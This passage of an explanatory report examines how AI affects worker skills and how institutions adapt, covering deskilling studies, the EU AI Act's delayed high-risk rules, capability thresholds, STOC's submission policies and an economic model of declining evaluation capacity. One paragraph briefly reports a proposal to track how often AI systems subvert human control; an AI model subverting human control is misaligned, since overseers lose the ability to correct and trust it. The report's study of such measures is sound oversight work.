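Whether experienced workers lose skills they already have is less certain. The best-known field evidence is a retrospective study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou (2025), which compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish endoscopy centres introduced it. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But Margondai and colleagues point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. A single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors who were already good at detection improved after working with AI, even in examinations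 without it.

Evidence from older technologies is mixed. A 2014 study of airline pilots, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that automation had left their hand-flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Supervising an AI agent requires the same three abilities. But two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators generally helped pupils' mathematical skills. That finding may not apply to AI, which can take over the whole problem, whereas pupils with calculators still had to decide which sum to do. So far, there is good evidence that handing over a task can stop beginners from learning it, but only weak evidence that it makes experts forget what they know.

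### Training methods that researchers have tested

An AI tutor can prevent much of the harm to beginners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. An ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but students who had used it did 17% worse than those who hadn't on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm, but its users did not do clearly better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

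Frequent feedback can teach people where a particular system fails. Marvin's partners learned where it failed because the game showed them the result of every decision, and they learned simple, consistent patterns of failure more easily than complicated or random ones. Most jobs give much slower feedback. A lawyer may not find out for years, if ever, that an agent missed a clause. Margondai and colleagues suggest that employers plant known errors in AI output and record how many the reviewers catch. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 14 has an estimated detection rate of 70%, give or take about 20 points. This is precise enough to expose someone who approves everything, but not to rank good reviewers.

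People who practise checking claims only with AI's help may not keep the skill themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people judged claims with an AI over several weeks. They did better with its help, but their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims straight after using it declined. Airlines require pilots to keep practising manual flying, and Margondai and colleagues recommend that people schedule unaided practice in any skill they want to keep. Teachers of endoscopy have proposed similar sessions with the AI switched off. Unaided practice is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how much a worker needs to stay able to catch an agent's mistakes.

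### The same skills under four outcomes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from years in which AI improved quickly, so it applies most directly to lasting growth. At a plateau, knowledge of AI's failures would gradually become part of each profession's ordinary expertise. A legal halt would have a similar effect while it lasted. It would also create work for inspectors who understand how companies train models, and they would have to keep that knowledge current in case development resumed.

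In an end state run by machines, most of these skills would lose their economic value, and whether people still set the goals would depend more on their power than on their skill.

People who don't know which outcome to expect have good reason to learn a field well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and to keep practising without AI. Both make sense whether AI keeps improving or plateaus. In Anthropic's data, most of the gain came from reaching an intermediate level, which takes far less time than mastery. Tricks for a particular model are quick to learn, so people can pick them up when they need them.

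In the table, E marks entries that experiments or usage data support, and A marks entries that rest on argument.

| Skill | Lasting growth | Plateau | Machine-run end state | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks for one model | lose most of their value within a year or two (E) | last as long as the model stays in use (A) | no economic value (A) | last until development resumes (A) |
| Knowledge of current failures | needs relearning after updates (E) | lasts, and people can teach it from manuals (A) | little value (A) | lasts until development resumes (A) |
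| Judging when to trust and how to check | useful, but many people do it badly (E); may carry over between systems (A) | valuable and easier to teach (A) | valuable only if people can still follow the work (A) | valuable, including to inspectors (A) |
| Domain expertise | improves results with current coding agents (E); helps less where AI is stronger (E) | keeps its value where AI remains weak (A) | mostly personal or cultural value (A) | keeps its value where existing AI is weak (A) |
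| Setting goals and answering for results | people still make most planning decisions in coding sessions (E); may need fewer people (A) | lasting role, especially where law requires it (A) | depends on whether people keep control (A) | lasting role while people remain in charge (A) |

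## How institutions can work with systems that keep changing

A hospital that expects AI progress to settle down can redesign its procedures once and keep them, but one that expects AI to keep improving needs a way of revising them that is practical to repeat. Research on organisations offers a model for each case.

### Two models of organisational change

In 1947 the social psychologist Kurt Lewin described planned change as a sequence that textbooks now call unfreeze, change, refreeze. A group loosens its old habits, moves to new ones, and fixes the new ones so that it doesn't slip back. Lewin had tested ways of doing this during the Second World War, when the American government wanted households to eat more kidneys, hearts and sweetbreads. Only 3% of the women who heard a lecture later served one of these meats for the first time, compared with 32% of those who discussed the matter and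 decided as a group. He thought deciding together helped freeze the new habit.

Karl Weick and Robert Quinn's *Organizational Change and Development* (1999) calls this kind of change "episodic" and contrasts it with continuous change, in which people make many small adjustments that add up. When change is continuous, managers work in a different order: freeze, rebalance, unfreeze. A law firm could do this with AI agents by writing down every few months how its lawyers actually check contracts, moving the checks to wherever the current agent fails, and then letting the lawyers go back to adapting as they work.

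Lewin's model suits a plateau, or a legal halt that people expect to last. It could also describe the passage to a machine-run end state as one very large change, though people might not control the refreezing. The continuous change approach suits lasting growth, provided each new AI model alters the work only a little. Small adjustments won't be enough when a release takes over a whole stage of a job. Most organisations can combine the two approaches. A hospital could keep a fixed rule that a named doctor is responsible for every diagnosis, while continuing to revise the list of scans that AI may read alone.

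### The EU's 16-month delay

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. It also moved the deadline for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices by a year, to August 2028.

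If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 22-fold in those 16 months:

2^(16 / 3.6) ≈ 22

At the faster pace, the best public time horizon would rise during the delay from 27 hours to about 590, or nearly 15 working weeks. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would grow about fivefold. The decision to delay itself took eight months to go from proposal to law, long enough for the horizon to grow 4.7-fold at the faster pace.

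The law will not become 22 times less useful in that time, because time horizons describe the best models, mostly on software tasks. A tool that ranks job applicants may be far simpler, and it can discriminate at any level of capability. The Act's duties to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee a system are general enough to apply to systems that don't exist yet. Technical standards, which explain how to meet those duties, are more likely to become outdated. A standard that requires a person to review each decision might work for a system that makes 50 decisions a day, but would hardly work for agents that run unattended for weeks.

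The European Union officially attributes the delay of its high-risk AI rules to late technical standards and late national authorities, which made compliance harder than expected, rather than to fast AI progress. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the EU was not backing down from its rules, and also mentions lobbying by large technology firms. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the lawyer Joerg Heidrich calls the original date practically impossible to meet. The EU would probably have missed it even without further AI progress.

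The delay has a longer effect on systems that companies introduce before the new deadline. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties will apply to those systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such changes. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can avoid the duties by leaving it alone, but not if it substantially improves the system in 2028. This rewards firms for keeping old systems. But if AI improves quickly, most firms will want to replace theirs, and the duties will apply to them sooner.

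The European Commission had first proposed a more flexible timetable than the fixed dates legislators chose. Under that plan, described in CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were ready, with the present deadlines as the latest possible dates. This would have matched the law's timing to actual preparation, but it would also have given businesses "a moving target", in the words of CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, because the Commission could have started the countdown at any time.

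### Designs for a moving target

Other rules change when AI reaches a measured level. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which gives its developer extra duties. Compute is easy to count but is only a stand-in for capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, after three years a developer can match a model trained at the threshold with a twenty-seventh of the compute, about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, and avoid the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but somebody has to notice that it needs changing.

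A threshold can also refer to capability directly. Anthropic's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model could seriously help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 the company applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule this out, although it hadn't shown that the model had the ability. Taking precautions before the evidence is conclusive is probably the right way to treat uncertainty. How regulators treat uncertainty can also determine whether a rule applies. A rule for models with time horizons above 20 hours would cover Claude Opus 4.6 if they used the top of METR's range, 66 hours, but not if they used its estimate of 12 hours.

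*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may miss what happens when companies automate their research. It proposes measures such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert human control. No single measure is reliable, so the paper suggests reading several together. For example, if a company used AI for more of its important decisions and also found more defects in AI-generated work, regulators would have a stronger reason to act than if they saw only one of these changes. Companies may not want to publish such figures, so the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting.

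Legislators can also set a date by which they must review a rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The EU's AI Act has a review clause for its list of banned practices, and in 2026 the EU added systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That ban began to apply in December, 28 months after the Act came into force.

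An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. Colorado passed a general "sunset" law in 1976 under which state agencies closed unless legislators renewed them. About 35 states copied it within five years, but around a dozen later repealed or suspended their versions, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom led to a large agency closing. Expiry dates are also risky for safety rules, which a divided legislature could let lapse by accident.

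The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specialised design for medical software, called the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test and release each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need one. In February 2020 the FDA authorised such a plan along with software that guides users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in 2022. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale.

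These plans work best for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. They are much less suited to a general-purpose model that acquires abilities nobody planned. A good plan would limit new mistakes as well as total mistakes. Suppose an old version reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly and an update reads 930. The update could still misread up to 70 of the 900 that doctors had learned to trust the system to read, much as the updated Marvin could fail where its users relied on it. FDA approvals show that manufacturers can use the procedure, but not that the later updates helped patients.

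Any rule that depends on a test has to keep working after the test becomes too easy. Evaluators can replace the test and still track progress if they link the old and new versions through models that have taken both, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with its benchmarks. A law that names one benchmark would need an amendment each time the benchmark is replaced. It is safer for the law to name a body that chooses the test and require it to publish results on both versions before it switches. Without those results, a model could cross a legal threshold merely because the scale had changed.

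| Design | What prompts a change | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | a test result | stricter duties apply, if the test still works |
| Review date | the calendar | the old rule stays |
| Expiry date | the calendar | the rule lapses |
| Change control plan | the manufacturer's update | the approved version stays in use |
| Company safety framework | a new model or the company's own decision | existing commitments stay |

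Thresholds and change control plans take less work when AI progress slows, because fewer models cross a threshold and manufacturers make fewer updates. Reviews and expiry dates take about as much work at a plateau as during rapid growth. At the current pace, however, time horizons would grow tenfold between yearly reviews.

### A conference changes its rules

Academic conferences can revise their rules faster than legislatures, and some have already had to because of AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI now lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Such authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their results, and too many such papers would leave the programme committee no time for proper discussion.

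For 2027 the STOC committee limited each author to five papers and required submissions to be public and name their authors. Authors also have to record a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers are supposed to judge the papers themselves. A year earlier, STOC's main experiment with AI was to offer authors automated feedback before they submitted.

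The video tests whether authors understand a proof, separately from whether they can produce one. The two used to go together. But the videos take time to watch. By November STOC listed 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours. If only one person watched each video, that would be seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The committee expects reviewers to use them mainly when they doubt that the authors understand a paper. A determined author could also read out an explanation written by AI, so a short live interview would be a better test, though harder to organise.

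It's too early to say whether the rules work. Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the limit, but they also rose by 50% and 66% at two similar conferences and tripled at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without the rules. A limit of five papers per author also can't prevent growth from new authors who submit one paper each. The committee calls the policies experiments and intends to learn from them. Recording how often a video changed a reviewer's mind would help it do so.

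Other academic bodies are trying different rules. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, limits each author to 12 submissions. According to Maruccia in TechSpot, the preprint site arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. This rule catches careless authors, but someone who deletes the leftover sentence can pass without understanding a proof in the paper.

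### Curricula that go out of date

Schools change much more slowly. A child who starts school in 2026 will leave in about 2038, and lessons on particular AI products will be out of date by then. The OECD and the European Commission try to avoid this problem in their AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary education. Their 2025 draft set out 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. One competence was deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output. Teachers can keep teaching this and update the examples as systems change.

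A framework's wording may stay current longer than the skills taught under it. A pupil who learned in 2023 to spot fake photographs by counting fingers could judge that year's images, but the method soon became misleading. She would need to learn how to check where a picture came from, and a framework can't ensure that her teacher teaches this. The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029, which should give some evidence of whether pupils can apply these competences to systems they haven't met before.

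The EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who worked with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission proposed dropping this duty for employers, but legislators kept a weaker version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Employers now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, such as job-specific training. The weaker duty suits continuous change better, since a level that is sufficient in January may not be sufficient in June. But employers can also meet it more easily with just a yearly presentation. People who oversee high-risk systems still have to be competent.

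### What constant revision costs

Rules that change often are hardest on small organisations. Suppose the rules are revised four times a year, and each revision takes a firm 100 hours to study, document and explain to staff. That uses 2.5% of working time at a firm of ten people, but only 0.025% at a firm of a thousand. The Digital Omnibus reduces this burden by extending simpler paperwork and lower fines to firms with fewer than 750 employees. Small regulators, charities and schools have the same problem, usually without a compliance department. They would benefit if larger bodies published tested procedures for them to copy.

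Frequent change also weakens legal certainty by making it harder for people to know in advance what the law will require of them. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that waited lost nothing. Some will probably wait again, although Legal 500 advises them not to count on another extension. The delay has not satisfied opponents of the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has postponed the problem without fixing it.

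A company that can revise its own commitments can loosen them just when they begin to matter. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar protections. Some of these changes may be reasonable. Anthropic could fairly argue that stopping while others continued would achieve little, and a company that can never correct a badly written rule will write vaguer rules.

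One safeguard would be to let companies add protections at once but require them to announce any reduction months ahead and let outsiders comment. California has a weaker version of this, a law that requires large developers to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks within 30 days. The law makes it public when a developer weakens its protections but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

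### When the ability to judge runs down

All these designs need people who can tell good work from bad. The economist Nguyen (2026), in *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era*, calls this ability "epistemic capital" and treats it as a stock that wears out, like a road. It includes peer review, shared benchmarks and tools that detect recycled work.

The model divides knowledge into frontier work, F, which opens up new research, and derivative work, R, which recombines what people already know. The quality of the whole is the frontier share:

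Q = F / (F + R)

AI makes derivative work cheaper faster than it makes frontier work cheaper, so Q falls. Researchers who rely on the accumulated stock then become less productive, and evaluators who learn from it make more mistakes. Public epistemic capital decays each year at a rate of

0.03 + 0.05 · (1 − Q)

At the starting value, Q = 0.85, the stock decays at 3.75% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 18 years. The decay speeds up as Q falls. In the unregulated version of the model, nobody pays to rebuild the stock, because everyone benefits from public evaluation whether they pay or not.

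In the main simulation, which starts in late 2024, evaluators' judgment becomes so weak after about 15 years that even the strictest screening can't keep Q from eventually falling too far. Nguyen calls this the "governance trap". The "derivative trap", in which frontier knowledge starts to shrink, follows at about year 24. In the nine years between, official figures still show healthy innovation because weakened evaluators count recycled work as new. Doing nothing leaves people worse off than the best policy would, by the equivalent of 6.8% of their consumption.

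The order of the remedies matters too. Screening alone recovers 1.8% of consumption, and adding investment in evaluators raises the gain to 3.9%. Research subsidies help only once both are in place, because until then much of the money funds more derivative work.

The dates are far less certain than they look. If the base rate of decay is 2% instead of 3%, the governance trap arrives in year 20, and at 4% it arrives in year 12. Nguyen admits that the evidence for several new parameters is limited, and that his closed economy can't borrow evaluators or methods from abroad. He also treats the share of scientific abstracts that AI has modified, 22.5% in computer science by September 2024, as a sign of falling quality. But a researcher who asks AI to polish her English may still be reporting a discovery. The model also assumes that AI helps recombination much more than original work. That is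 harder to believe now that AI, according to STOC, has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems.

Nguyen's advice to fund evaluation first is more convincing than his dates. STOC's committee already uses reviewers' time to check whether authors understand their papers. A regulator that uses capability thresholds likewise needs staff who can recognise a faulty test, and it has to train and keep them before a test result is in dispute.
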